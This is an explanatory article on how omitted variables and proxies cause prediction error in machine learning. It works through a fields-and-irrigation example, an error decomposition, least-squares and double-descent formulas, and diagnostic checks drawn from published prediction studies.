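# Omitted variables in machine-learning prediction: how missing factors and stand-in groups cause error, and what to do about it

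## Predictors, missing variables and three kinds of prediction

In machine learning and statistics, a predictor is a rule that takes known features of a case, such as a patient, a loan or a field of wheat, and guesses something unknown about it. The known features are the predictor's inputs, and the unknown thing is the outcome. A learned predictor is one that an algorithm has fitted to past cases with recorded outcomes. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) point out in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that this requires only a large dataset of inputs and outcomes, an algorithm that finds a mapping from one to the other, and a measure of how well the mapping does. It doesn't require knowing why the inputs and the outcome are related.

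A model's inputs almost never include everything that affects the outcome, and the missing variables make its predictions less accurate. *Where risk becomes visible* (Khattab, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect for kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes. It compares five models built from the records of the same 39,431 people, each with one more group of variables than the last. The smallest model used age, sex, other illnesses, family history and genetic risk. The others added, in turn, laboratory values, medicines, trends over repeated measurements, and social circumstances such as insurance and isolation. The smallest model had a 0.673 chance of ranking a random person who later developed the disease above a random person who did not, and the fullest had a 0.797 chance. Guessing would give 0.5. With the false-alarm rate fixed at about one in ten, the share of future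 cases that the model caught rose from 27% to 49%. These figures don't show how many of the missed cases further variables would catch.

### The best guess from given inputs

Squared error is a common way to score a predictor of a number. It is the difference between the guess and the actual outcome, multiplied by itself, so a guess that is 3 off scores 9 and one that is 6 off scores 36. The mean squared error is the average of these scores over many cases. Large misses count heavily, and a guess that is too high scores the same as one that is too low by the same amount.

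Under this measure the best possible guess has a simple form. Gather all the cases that share the same input values. A predictor has nothing with which to tell them apart, so it returns one number, m, for the whole group. Write y for the outcome of a case and ȳ for the group's average outcome. Then, whatever m is,

average of (y − m)² = average of (y − ȳ)² + (ȳ − m)²

The first term on the right is the variance, the spread of the outcomes around their own average, and it doesn't depend on m. The second term is zero when m equals ȳ and positive otherwise. So the best guess is the average outcome among cases that share those inputs. Guessing this average for each combination of input values gives the best predictor overall, which textbooks call the conditional mean and write E[Y | X]. A Carnegie Mellon University lecture presents the argument in this order, and a University of Washington lecture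 proves the result for any predictor at once.

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among cases with identical inputs, whereas under absolute error it is the median. An algorithm trained on a finite number of records only approximates the best predictor. Cases with identical inputs may also differ in ways that the inputs leave out, and the average hides those differences.

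### Populations, omitted variables and confounders

A population is the full set of cases that a dataset represents or that somebody wants predictions for, and these two sets often differ. A subpopulation is all the cases that share given values of some factors, such as women over sixty who smoke. An omitted variable is a factor that affects the outcome but is not among the predictor's inputs. Ribeiro (2025) notes in *Sample observed effects* that even with very many recorded variables, researchers struggle to claim that they have accounted for every relevant difference between cases.

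A confounder is a narrower category, a variable that affects both the outcome and another factor whose effect someone wants to know. Hernán and colleagues use the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant death. Women who smoke while pregnant differ from those who don't in diet, drinking and access to prenatal care, all of which affect the baby's risk of dying. To forecast infant deaths, a researcher can give an algorithm all of these variables and let it learn how they relate to the outcome, but estimating the effect of smoking requires comparing smokers and non-smokers who are alike on the confounders.

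Birthweight looks like a confounder because it is associated with both smoking and infant death, but smoking itself affects it. After adjusting for it, analysts find that among babies of low birthweight, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers. The formal definition in *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) excludes such cases because it requires a confounder to precede the exposure. A confounder must also belong to some minimal sufficient set, which is a group of factors that removes all the confounding when held fixed, but would not if any one of them were left out. A factor that can reduce confounding but never eliminate it is a "surrogate confounder". A looser definition, which counts any earlier factor as a confounder if adjusting for it changes the estimated effect, does not meet the paper's requirements for a definition.

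Omitting a variable can make predictions less accurate even if the variable is not a confounder. For example, rain on the day of harvest affects a crop whether or not it is related to how the farmer treated the field, so a model that omits rain is less accurate.

### A running example

Take a population of fields. Let a be 1 if the farmer irrigates the field and 0 if not, let b be 1 if the soil is deep and 0 if it is shallow, and let y be the size of the crop. Suppose that

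y = 10 + 4a + 6b + noise

where the noise stands for everything else (weather, pests, luck), has nothing to do with a or b, averages zero and has a variance of 4. Farmers irrigate half of the fields. Those with deep soil are keener to do so, with the result that the soil is deep in 80% of irrigated fields and in only 20% of the others. The records contain a and y. Nobody wrote down b.

| Irrigated (a) | Deep soil (b) | Share of all fields | Average crop |
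|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 14 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 20 |

A predictor whose only input is a must give one number for all unirrigated fields. The best number is their average yield, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2. For irrigated fields it is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 20 = 18.8. A sound algorithm with plenty of records will reach these two averages, although no type of field in the table averages 11.2 or 18.8. They are the correct average yields for each value of a. The averages differ by 7.6, although irrigation adds only 4, because most irrigated fields also have deep soil. Statisticians call this distortion omitted-variable bias. Soil depth is here both an omitted variable and a confounder of the effect of irrigation.

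### Where the variable goes missing

In the example, soil depth is missing both from the training records and at prediction time. According to *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026), most research on hidden confounders in reinforcement learning (learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow) assumes this case. Researchers then cannot determine the effect of an action from the data. Instead, they calculate bounds on it, for example, or run sensitivity analyses, which estimate how much the answer would change if there were a hidden factor of a given strength.

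A variable can also be missing from training yet known at the moment of use, as when a farmer knows that the soil is shallow but the predictor has no input for soil depth. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) gives the example of two medical laboratories. Lab A records lifestyle, a blood test and who has the disease. Lab B records the same blood test and genomic data, and wants to predict the disease but has no record of who has it. Lab A's ideal predictor averages over the genes it did not measure, and Lab B's averages over lifestyle. At any given blood-test result, averaging Lab A's predictor over lifestyle must give the same figure as averaging Lab B's over genes. Guo and colleagues prove that this constraint and Lab A's predictor are not enough to determine Lab B's, because functions arbitrarily far from the right one also satisfy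 the constraint.

Guo and colleagues do find that Lab A's errors can help. If the unmeasured genes matter more at some blood values than at others, the errors will vary with those values. Under strong assumptions, including that the causes are independent of one another, this pattern can be used to work out how the genes act. They present their method as a proof of concept that isn't robust enough for real laboratories.

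The remaining possibility is that a variable is in the training records but unavailable when the model is used. In *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) gave the name runtime confounding to cases where this variable is a confounder. Their main example is a child-abuse hotline, where a call worker decides whether to investigate an allegation partly from what the caller says. The agency records the call, but its software cannot process speech fast enough to use it in a risk score while the worker is deciding. In other settings, there may be legal or ethical obstacles to using a variable such as race, or a university may insist on a simple tool that uses grades and ignores notes of meetings with students.

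For an ordinary forecast, having the missing variable in training may make the target easier to learn, but the target is still the average outcome given the remaining inputs. Work on "privileged information", an older name for variables available only in training, exploits this. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) describes a classic method that uses the extra variable to estimate how hard each training example is to classify, then discards the variable.

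Missing variables matter more when a prediction guides a decision. Coston and colleagues consider an agency that has tended to help the families at greatest risk. Suppose it trains a model on the families it did not help, to predict what happens without help, and drops the variables that guided its staff. The model will underestimate the risk, because the families left alone were the safer ones. An analyst can correct for this only because the old records still contain those variables. Without a correction, more data does not solve the problem. In the simulations in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026), a method that ignored the missing confounders produced prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain the outcome at a stated rate) with the wrong coverage at every sample size, and the coverage error grew as the number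 of missing confounders rose from 5 to 15.

### Three prediction tasks

The effect of a missing variable also depends on the kind of prediction. The simplest task is to predict a new case from the same population, such as another field in the same district. A harder one is to predict a case from a different population, such as a field in another region. Clinical researchers call accuracy for new patients from the same population reproducibility, and accuracy for patients from a different but plausibly related population transportability. *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* takes these terms from earlier work by Justice and colleagues. The third task is to predict a case after someone changes a factor, such as a field after the farmer starts irrigating it. Hernán and colleagues call this counterfactual prediction, because it concerns what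 would happen if the world were different.

A predictor can do the simplest of these three kinds of prediction very well and fail at the other two. The figure of 18.8 is right for irrigated fields in the home district because most of them have deep soil. Where deep soil is rare, irrigated fields average close to 14. Irrigating a shallow field does not deepen its soil, so 18.8 would be too high for that field too. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) explains that a purely statistical model is accurate only while the conditions that produced its data stay the same. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but adding storks would not raise the birth rate.

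Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested whether models still predict well in a different population, using five trials of antipsychotic drugs with 1,513 patients in all. They trained models to predict which patients would improve and scored them by balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The models averaged 0.72 on the patients used for training, 0.60 on patients held back from the same trial, and 0.54 on patients from the other trials. The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 comes from scoring models on their own training data. Only the further fall to 0.54 reflects the change of population, and 0.60 was already a modest score. Training on four trials and predicting the fifth also gave 0.54. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the trials may not have recorded what distinguishes one group of patients from another, possibly social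 circumstances. But recruitment and treatment also varied between trials, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

The performance of Khattab and colleagues' kidney models dropped in a similar way. The team ran the model that uses four groups of variables, without retraining it, on 9,818 patients of a New York hospital system. It scored 0.659, below the 0.673 that even the smallest model scored on the original population.

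A model that forecasts risk accurately can still mislead decisions about treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of heart disease fitted to more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medicine entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Both numbers may be accurate for the groups they describe, but it would be dangerous to treat them as a reason to stop taking the medicine. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably both led doctors to prescribe the medicine and raised the risk.

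More accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to better treatment decisions. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a small mathematical example with two worlds. In one, each unit of dose raises the outcome by one unit, and the average dose is 1. In the other, each unit of dose lowers the outcome by one unit, and the average dose is −1 (measured from some reference level). The treatment adds 1 to the outcome on average in both worlds, so a predictor that does not take the dose as an input is identical and perfectly calibrated in both, even though the right treatment decisions are opposite. A record of each patient's dose would be enough to tell these worlds apart, because the doses are unrelated to the patients' condition. Such a record is not enough when doctors choose doses based on condition, as they usually do.

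This is also why an ordinary validation study can mislead. It checks predictions under the past treatment policy, but the model is meant to change that policy. *From algorithms to action* (2022) warns that models which pass such a study can still harm patients. Hernán and colleagues go further and argue that no measure computed from observational data alone can assess a causal estimate, because the estimate rests on assumptions about what causes what. They allow an exception for systems with known rules. An algorithm that plays the board game Go can predict the result of a move it has never made, because it has the full rules and the full position and can play as many games as it likes. Doctors choosing a dose of epoetin, a drug for anaemia in kidney patients, don't know all the rules or the patient's full condition, and they can't run unlimited trials.

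## Two sources of error: too few records and missing variables

A predictor makes errors on new cases from the same population as its training records, even when nobody changes a treatment or uses the model in a new district. The expected squared error is the sum of four parts, and collecting more records of the same kind shrinks only one of them.

### Splitting the expected squared error

Write x for the inputs that the predictor has, z for the relevant variables that it lacks, and y for the outcome. Let f be the average outcome among cases that share both x and z, and let g be the average among cases that share only x. Let h be the most accurate predictor of the form that the analyst has chosen, for instance a weighted sum of the inputs. Last, let ĥ be the predictor that the algorithm produces from n records. Then

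y − ĥ = (y − f) + (f − g) + (g − h) + (h − ĥ)

and the expected squared error is the sum of the averages of the four squared gaps.

| Part of the error | Average of | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | (y − f)² | Nothing, if z holds every relevant variable |
| Omission error | (f − g)² | Recording the missing variables |
| Form error | (g − h)² | A model form that fits the true relationship better |
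| Estimation error | (h − ĥ)² | More records |

Squaring the sum of gaps gives these four squares plus products of different gaps, so the split holds if every product averages zero. Among cases that share x and z, the gaps f − g, g − h and h − ĥ are constants (ĥ comes from other records), and y − f averages zero by the definition of f, so any product containing y − f averages zero. Among cases that share only x, g − h and h − ĥ are still constants, and f − g averages zero because g is the average of f over those cases, so the products of f − g with those two gaps also average zero.

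The remaining term, the product of g − h and h − ĥ, averages zero if the model is a weighted sum of the inputs. In that case, g − h must be uncorrelated with every input, since otherwise a different weight would lower the error and h would not be the best model of that form. It is therefore also uncorrelated with h − ĥ, which is itself a weighted sum of the inputs. For other model forms, the product may not average zero, and analysts then define the estimation error as the whole excess of ĥ's error over h's.

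*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) calls the step from f to g "misspecification bias". Textbooks often give three terms instead of four. The version that Shmueli (2010) quotes in *To Explain or to Predict?* has the variance of the outcome, the squared bias from a wrong model, and the variance from using a sample.

A similar split exists for predictors that output probabilities. Their usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) shows that expected log loss is the uncertainty left in the outcome given the available information, plus a penalty for how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. A more complex model can reduce only the penalty, so reducing the remaining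 uncertainty requires more information.

The line between the noise floor and omission error depends on which variables count as available in principle. In the fields example, the noise has a variance of 4 and includes weather. Suppose rainfall accounts for 1.5 of that variance. If rainfall counts as available because a rain gauge could measure it, the noise floor drops to 2.5, the omission error rises by 1.5, and the total stays the same. For this reason, Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that "irreducible" error is irreducible only relative to the information at hand, and that researchers can't know how much of it better measurement would remove.

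### The four parts in the example

For the fields, f is the average crop for a field's exact type (10, 14, 16 or 20), and the noise around it has a variance of 4. A predictor whose only input is irrigation must use g, which is 11.2 for unirrigated fields and 18.8 for irrigated ones. Among unirrigated fields, the 80% with shallow soil average 1.2 less than g and the 20% with deep soil average 4.8 more. The omission error is therefore

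0.8 × 1.2² + 0.2 × 4.8² = 5.76

and it is the same for irrigated fields, where the proportions are the other way round. The best predictor from irrigation alone has an expected squared error of 4 + 5.76 = 9.76. That holds at any sample size, because the figure describes the best predictor and not one fitted to a sample.

A fitted predictor does a little worse because it uses estimated group averages. If half of the n records are of irrigated fields, each group's average comes from n/2 crops with a variance of 9.76, so its expected squared error is 9.76 ÷ (n/2). With 20 records this adds 0.98 to the predictor's error, for a total of 10.74. With 1,000 records it adds 0.02. With a million records the total would be 9.76 to two decimal places, and more records could not bring it below that.

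Soil depth on its own contributes 9 to the variance of the crop (36 × 0.5 × 0.5). The omission error is smaller because irrigation partly stands in for soil depth. If farmers had irrigated at random, the best predictor from irrigation alone would have an error of 13. The confounding that distorts the estimated effect of irrigation also improves the forecast.

In Hastie and colleagues' general rule for linear relationships and normally distributed variables, the omission error is the variance in the omitted variables' contribution that the recorded inputs cannot predict. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) uses the same expression for the predictive loss from dropping inputs. Omitting a variable with a large effect adds little error if the recorded inputs nearly determine it.

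The example has no form error so far, since a weighted sum with an intercept can match both 11.2 and 18.8. It could have some if both variables were in the records and irrigation added 5 more on deep soil than on shallow. The four averages would then be 10, 14, 16 and 25. If the analyst fitted one effect for irrigation and one for soil, with no interaction between them, the best fit would give 9.5, 16, 18 and 24.5. These are off by 0.5 for the two common types of field and by 2 for the two rare types, which makes a form error of 1. More records wouldn't shrink it. A new input equal to irrigation times soil depth would remove it, and the analyst could compute that input from columns already in the records.

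Under-sampling means having too few records, overall or for some combination of variables. It causes estimation error, which shrinks as suitable records are added. For example, only a tenth of all fields are irrigated and shallow, so a sample of 20 contains two of them on average. Adding a thousand records of unirrigated fields would not show how water affects shallow soil. Mis-specification means that the model cannot represent the true relationship, because inputs are missing (omission error) or because its form is wrong (form error). More records of the same kind do not reduce either error.

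### An exact formula for least squares

Least squares is the method of choosing the weights that minimise the squared error on the training records. For this method there is an exact formula for the expected error with missing inputs. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, studied how many inputs to use, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, restate their result and extend it. With p inputs and n records,

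expected squared error = (noise + omitted variance) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

where "noise" is the noise floor and "omitted variance" is the omission error.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The outcome is a weighted sum of all the variables, recorded and omitted, plus noise.
- The variables and the noise follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with an average of zero, and the noise is independent of the variables.
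- The records are independent of each other, and the new case comes from the same population.
- The analyst chose the inputs without looking at the outcomes.
- There are at least p + 2 records. With p + 1 or p records the expected error is infinite.

Belkin and colleagues also assume that the variables are independent of each other. The formula still holds for correlated normal variables if the omitted variance includes only the part that the recorded inputs can't predict.

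Omitted variables raise prediction error in two ways. The model lacks their contribution to the outcome, and its estimated weights become less accurate. In each training record, the outcome is a weighted sum of the recorded inputs plus a leftover, which combines noise with the omitted variables' contribution. Least squares cannot separate the two. In a finite sample, the leftovers correlate slightly with the inputs by chance, which shifts the weights away from their target values. The shifts tend to be larger when the leftovers have more variance. With n training records, each of the p weights adds (noise variance + omitted variance)/(n − p − 1) to the error on average. Hastie and colleagues call the part of this added error due to omitted variables "misspecification variance".

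The variables in the fields example take only the values 0 and 1, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly. The next example uses a predictor with 10 normally distributed inputs, a noise of 4 and one omitted variable that leaves a variance of 5.76.

| Records | Missing variable | Noise floor | Omission error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | left out | 4 | 5.76 | 2.50 | 12.26 |
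| 1,000 | left out | 4 | 5.76 | 0.10 | 9.86 |
| 50 | included | 4 | 0 | 1.16 | 5.16 |
| 1,000 | included | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 |

Of the 2.50 in the top row, about 1.5 comes from the omitted variable and 1.0 from the noise. Including the variable adds one more weight to estimate, yet it cuts the estimation error by more than half. Here 50 records with the variable are far better than 1,000 without it, though choosing between them in practice also depends on what each costs.

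*Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* (Rohlfs, 2022) names the two mechanisms that combine in the factor 1 + p/(n − p − 1). "Forbidden knowledge" is the leakage of the training records' leftovers into the fitted weights. It lowers the error on those records by a fraction that averages p/n and raises the error on new outcomes at the same input values by the same fraction. "Specialized training" occurs when some inputs happen to vary little in the training sample. The weights on those inputs are imprecise, which hardly matters until a new case has an unusual value for one of them. For the predictor with 50 records and the variable left out, the expected error is 7.81 on the training records, 11.71 on new outcomes at the same input values, and 12.26 on entirely new cases.

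### When leaving a variable out helps

Including a relevant variable with a small effect can make predictions less accurate when there are few records. With the same 10 inputs and noise of 4, but an omitted variance of 0.1 and only 20 records, leaving the variable out gives an error of 4.1 × (1 + 10/9) = 8.66. Including it, so that the predictor has every relevant variable, raises the error to 4 × (1 + 11/8) = 9.5.

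Setting the two versions of the formula equal shows where the balance tips. Leaving one variable out lowers the error exactly when

omitted variance < noise/(n − p − 2)

With 20 records and 10 inputs, the threshold is 4/8 = 0.5, and it falls as the number of records grows. For an omitted variance of 0.1, both predictors have an error of 5.1 at 52 records, and including the variable is better with more records than that. For an omitted variance of 5.76, including the variable is better at every sample size for which the formula gives a finite answer.

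Shmueli reports a similar condition, from Wu, Harris and McAuley, for leaving out any number of variables at once. Leaving them out improves prediction when the noise variance, multiplied by the number of variables dropped, exceeds the variation that those variables contribute across the training records and that the retained inputs can't reproduce. This is more likely when the data are noisy, the effects small, the inputs highly correlated or the sample small. More broadly, Shmueli argues that a more accurate predictor need not be a truer model, so it would be wrong to conclude from the errors of 8.66 and 9.5 that the eleventh variable has no effect.

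The same trade-off limits the total number of inputs. Using half as many inputs as records roughly doubles the error from noise and omitted variables. Breiman and Freedman found that the best number of inputs is a small fraction of the number of records.

### More inputs than records

Many modern models have more weights than training records, a condition called over-parameterisation. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the records perfectly. In the theory, the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Belkin and colleagues show that the expected error, infinite when p is within one of n, becomes finite again for larger p:

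used variance × (1 − n/p) + (noise + omitted variance) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

The "used variance" is the variance that the included inputs contribute to the outcome. The fitted weights miss some of it, because n records can't determine p weights when p is larger than n. But the factor that multiplies the noise and the omitted variance now shrinks as p grows. As p increases from small to large, the error can therefore fall, rise to a peak near p = n and fall again, a pattern called double descent.

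Belkin and colleagues give an example with 40 records, 100 variables that together contribute a variance of 1, and noise with a variance of 0.04. If the analyst picks variables at random, the formula gives an expected error of 1.04 with no inputs, 1.72 with 20 and 0.67 with all 100. An analyst who can't tell which variables matter therefore does best by using all of them. One who knows the order of importance in advance, which the paper calls "prescient" selection, can do much better. If the variables' contributions fall off in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, using only the 14 strongest gives an error of about 0.12.

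Hastie and colleagues analyse the misspecified case, in which some variables that affect the outcome are missing from the inputs. They let the number of inputs, p, and the number of records, n, grow together in a fixed ratio. For p below n their result agrees with Breiman and Freedman's, and the inputs need not be normally distributed as long as they are independent and extreme values are rare enough. When no relevant variable is missing and the inputs are independent with equal variances, the lowest error always occurs with p below n. When some are missing and each added input reveals more of the outcome, the lowest error can come after p = n. This happens if the signal exceeds the noise and the share of the signal left out shrinks slowly enough, as (1 + p/n)^(−a) with a at most 1 + noise/signal. These minima occur with the smallest-weights method. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty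 on large weights, has lower error at every ratio of inputs to records in this setting if the analyst tunes the penalty well.

In their most encouraging case for omitted variables, the records contain none of the true causes. The outcome depends on a few hidden variables, and every input is a noisy measurement of them. As the number of inputs grows, the measurement noise averages out, and the error keeps falling well past p = n. Many weak proxies can therefore partly replace a missing variable, because each one adds new information. Inputs that an analyst computes from irrigation alone add none, so they would not change the 5.76, however many there were.

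*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) finds that misspecification can cause double descent even without noise. In the formula above, too, omitted variance alone is enough to produce the peak near p = n. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives error formulas with noisy data for a second model, built from waves instead of normal variables. Belkin and colleagues had analysed this model only without noise.

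### What counts as mis-specification

Researchers use "misspecified" in different ways. Hastie and colleagues use it for a model that is missing inputs. The 2025 work on spiked regression uses it for an outcome that depends to different degrees on two components of the same inputs. Econometrics textbooks treat an omitted variable as a specification error, and they differ from these papers in substance as well as terminology.

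Spanos (2006), in *Revisiting the omitted variables argument*, objects that the textbook view merges statistical and substantive inadequacy. A regression is statistically adequate if its probability assumptions fit the recorded variables. Spanos lists five for the standard linear model: the outcome is normal given the inputs, its average is linear in them, its variance is constant, the records are independent, and the parameters don't change from record to record. None of the five requires that all relevant variables be present. A missing variable is instead a matter of substantive adequacy, or how well the model explains the phenomenon. Regressions with and without the variable can both be statistically adequate, but their coefficients are different quantities. In the fields example, the irrigation coefficient is 7.6 without soil depth and 4 with it.

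The distinction matters in practice because an analyst can test statistical assumptions on the records themselves. In the 10-input example all five hold, so testing them would not reveal the missing variable. In the fields example a test could detect the problem, because crops on unirrigated land cluster around 10, with a smaller group around 16, and so aren't normally distributed. Spanos regards repeated failure to find an adequate model as good grounds for suspecting a missing factor. But that inference can go wrong when the true relationship drifts over time and the model has no time trend, because almost any other variable that drifts will look important when the analyst adds it.

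Spanos also criticises the common check of estimating a coefficient with and without the extra variables and trusting it if it barely changes, because similar estimates can have very different uncertainty. In one hypothetical case, the estimate is 0.796 without the extra variables and 0.802 with them, but its standard error (a measure of uncertainty) rises from 0.012 to 1.2. With the extra variables included, the data are therefore compatible with no effect.

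The distinction matters less to somebody who only wants forecasts. Missing inputs and a wrong model form both leave error that more records can't remove, and Rohlfs treats them together, since an omitted interaction or curved relationship is formally also an omitted variable. Rohlfs's main point is that if the training cases and the new cases are random draws from one population, omission changes what the coefficient means without widening the gap between the error on a large training sample and the error on new cases. The omitted variable shifts the coefficient by the same amount in both groups. Irrigation stands in for soil depth just as well among next year's fields as among the recorded ones, so the coefficient of 7.6 remains the best one for forecasting them. Knowing the soil depth would still remove 5.76 from both errors. Rohlfs leaves aside the case of two different populations.

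The trouble is greater when the model is used to estimate something that nobody observed. A mis-specified model can forecast as well as its inputs allow and still get that quantity wrong. Suppose an analyst scores each field's soil by how far its crop exceeds the forecast from irrigation. Deep soil scores 4.8 on average if the field is unirrigated and 1.2 if it is irrigated. The 3.6 difference in scores for identical soil is the part of the soil's effect that the irrigation coefficient has absorbed. More records would make the two averages more precise without changing the difference between them, and the problem would not show up in the crop forecasts.

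Better forecasts sometimes indicate better estimates of an effect. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) tested this in simulations with generalised linear models, a family that extends linear regression to outcomes such as counts and yes-or-no events. The simulations compared models that shared the same assumptions about what causes what. When those assumptions led to an unbiased estimate of the effect, models that predicted new cases better also estimated the effect better in almost every scenario, but when the assumptions led to a biased estimate, better prediction sometimes went with worse estimates. An analyst who omits soil depth gets a biased estimate of irrigation's effect, and so can't use forecasting accuracy to tell whether that estimate has improved.

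## Finding out from data which error dominates

Testing a predictor on held-out cases (cases set aside before training) gives one figure for the total error, which combines estimation error, form error, omission error and the noise floor. Four checks help to separate these, and their order matters because each result affects how to interpret the next.

### Plotting error against the number of records

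To draw a learning curve, the analyst trains the predictor on random subsets of the records, from small to large, and measures each version's error on the same held-out cases. Small subsets vary a lot by chance, so it is best to draw many of each size and average their errors. If the error is still falling at the full sample size, the predictor is under-sampled. If the curve has levelled off, more records of the same kind will help little, and the remaining error is form error, omission error or noise.

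The earlier predictor with 10 inputs, a noise variance of 4 and an omitted variance of 5.76 has an expected error of 12.26 at 50 records, 10.86 at 100, 10.28 at 200 and 10.01 at 400. The limit is 9.76. Each doubling roughly halves the estimation error, so all further records together would reduce the error by about as much as the last doubling did. Here the last doubling reduced it by 0.27, and further records could reduce it by at most 0.25. This rule of thumb suits least squares with many more records than weights. With fewer records than weights, adding records can increase the error because of double descent.

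Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, followed learning curves much further. They ran a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. One dataset came from the LISS panel, a household survey with questions on health, work, values and plans for children. It had 987 training cases with known outcomes and 395 test cases. The other came from government registers, which cover income, jobs, education, housing and family ties but not whether people want children. It had about 4 million people for training and over a million for testing.

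The teams' scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Registers: best model | 0.59 |
| Registers: best model, training set cut to the survey's size | 0.50 |
| Registers: basic demographic facts only | 0.19 |
| Survey: best model | 0.76 |
| Survey: best model without plans for children | 0.65 |
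| Survey: plans for children only | 0.64 |
| Survey: basic demographic facts only | 0.25 |

The register model improved little beyond about 100,000 training records. For the survey, Sivak and colleagues looked up missing outcomes in the registers, which raised the number of usable training cases from 987 to 1,688. The survey model improved little beyond about 1,000 cases. They conclude that more records alone are unlikely to bring major improvements in either dataset.

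These curves have limits as evidence. The team retrained only the winning model for each dataset, and a more flexible model might have kept improving for longer. F1 scores yes-or-no answers, so it can stay flat while the predicted probabilities improve. A curve for the whole population can also level off while the error for a rare combination of factors is still falling.

### Comparing model families at the plateau

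Once the curve is flat, the analyst can fit several kinds of model to the same inputs. If a flexible model predicts clearly better than a simple one, the simple one had form error. If very different models level off at about the same error, form error is probably small, and most of the remaining error is omission error or noise.

In the births competition, the best register model was an ensemble of decision trees, which scored 0.59. A transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) trained on sequences of life events scored 0.57, as did a language model trained further on written life histories. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues also averaged the predictions of different models, trained new models on those predictions and pooled the models' input variables, but none of this improved on the best single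 model.

The language model's agreement is weak evidence that a different kind of model reaches the same limit, because the text it was given included a tree model's prediction. The language model's team reported that most of its score came from that prediction. The transformer doesn't have this problem.

The Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, had earlier produced similar results. Hundreds of researchers used surveys of American families, collected from a child's birth to age 9, to predict six outcomes at age 15. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes the task of predicting school grades, for which the teams had 12,942 variables and 2,121 training cases. The best entry had an R² of 0.19. R² is the share by which a model reduces the squared error of always guessing the average, so 0 means no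 improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. Across the six tasks, the best entries only modestly outperformed a regression on four variables chosen by an expert. The size of the error depended strongly on which family the models were predicting and only weakly on the technique.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, extended the exercise to 484 outcomes in the same study. They used 17 classes of model and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-input regression was 0.01.

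Form and sample size may still matter. With thousands of variables and about 2,000 families, every kind of model may have too few records to learn more than the simplest pattern, which could be why they all agree. In 31% of Cantrell and colleagues' outcomes, their procedure selected a model that did worse than the one-input regression, which was also a candidate. They attribute this to the difficulty of picking the best model from limited data. An analyst who picks the best of thousands of models by their test scores, and then reports the winner's score, will also overstate its accuracy, a problem known as the "winner's curse". Cantrell and colleagues avoided it by choosing models on one part of the data and scoring them on another.

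Different model families will also agree when they share the same poor inputs. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an attempt to use core sociodemographic facts to predict how long individuals live. The best model, a weighted combination of several algorithms, had an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. This suggests that a cleverer algorithm wouldn't predict lifespan well from those inputs either, but it doesn't show how well medical records would predict it.

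### Adding a variable for some of the records

If the models agree, the next step is to measure a new variable in a subset of cases before paying to measure it in all of them. In the fields example, the analyst could record soil depth in 400 fields, fit on 200 and test on the rest. The expected error would be about 9.9 without soil depth and about 4.1 with it. A drop like that points to omission error. A proxy, such as the type of vegetation on the field's edge, would also lower the error, but by less.

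The births study ran this test in reverse by removing the questions about plans for children. The best survey model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The score of another model, which used all the variables from recent years and so had the best chance of finding substitutes, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. On the survey's test cases, the register model had a mean squared error of 0.12, against 0.09 for a survey model, although the register model had learned from about 4 million records and the survey model from 1,688.

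In an example from Cantrell and colleagues, a regression predicting height at age 15 from the child's sex alone had an R² of 0.33. Adding one variable, the child's height percentile at age 9, raised it to 0.62, which matched the best result from their thousands of models.

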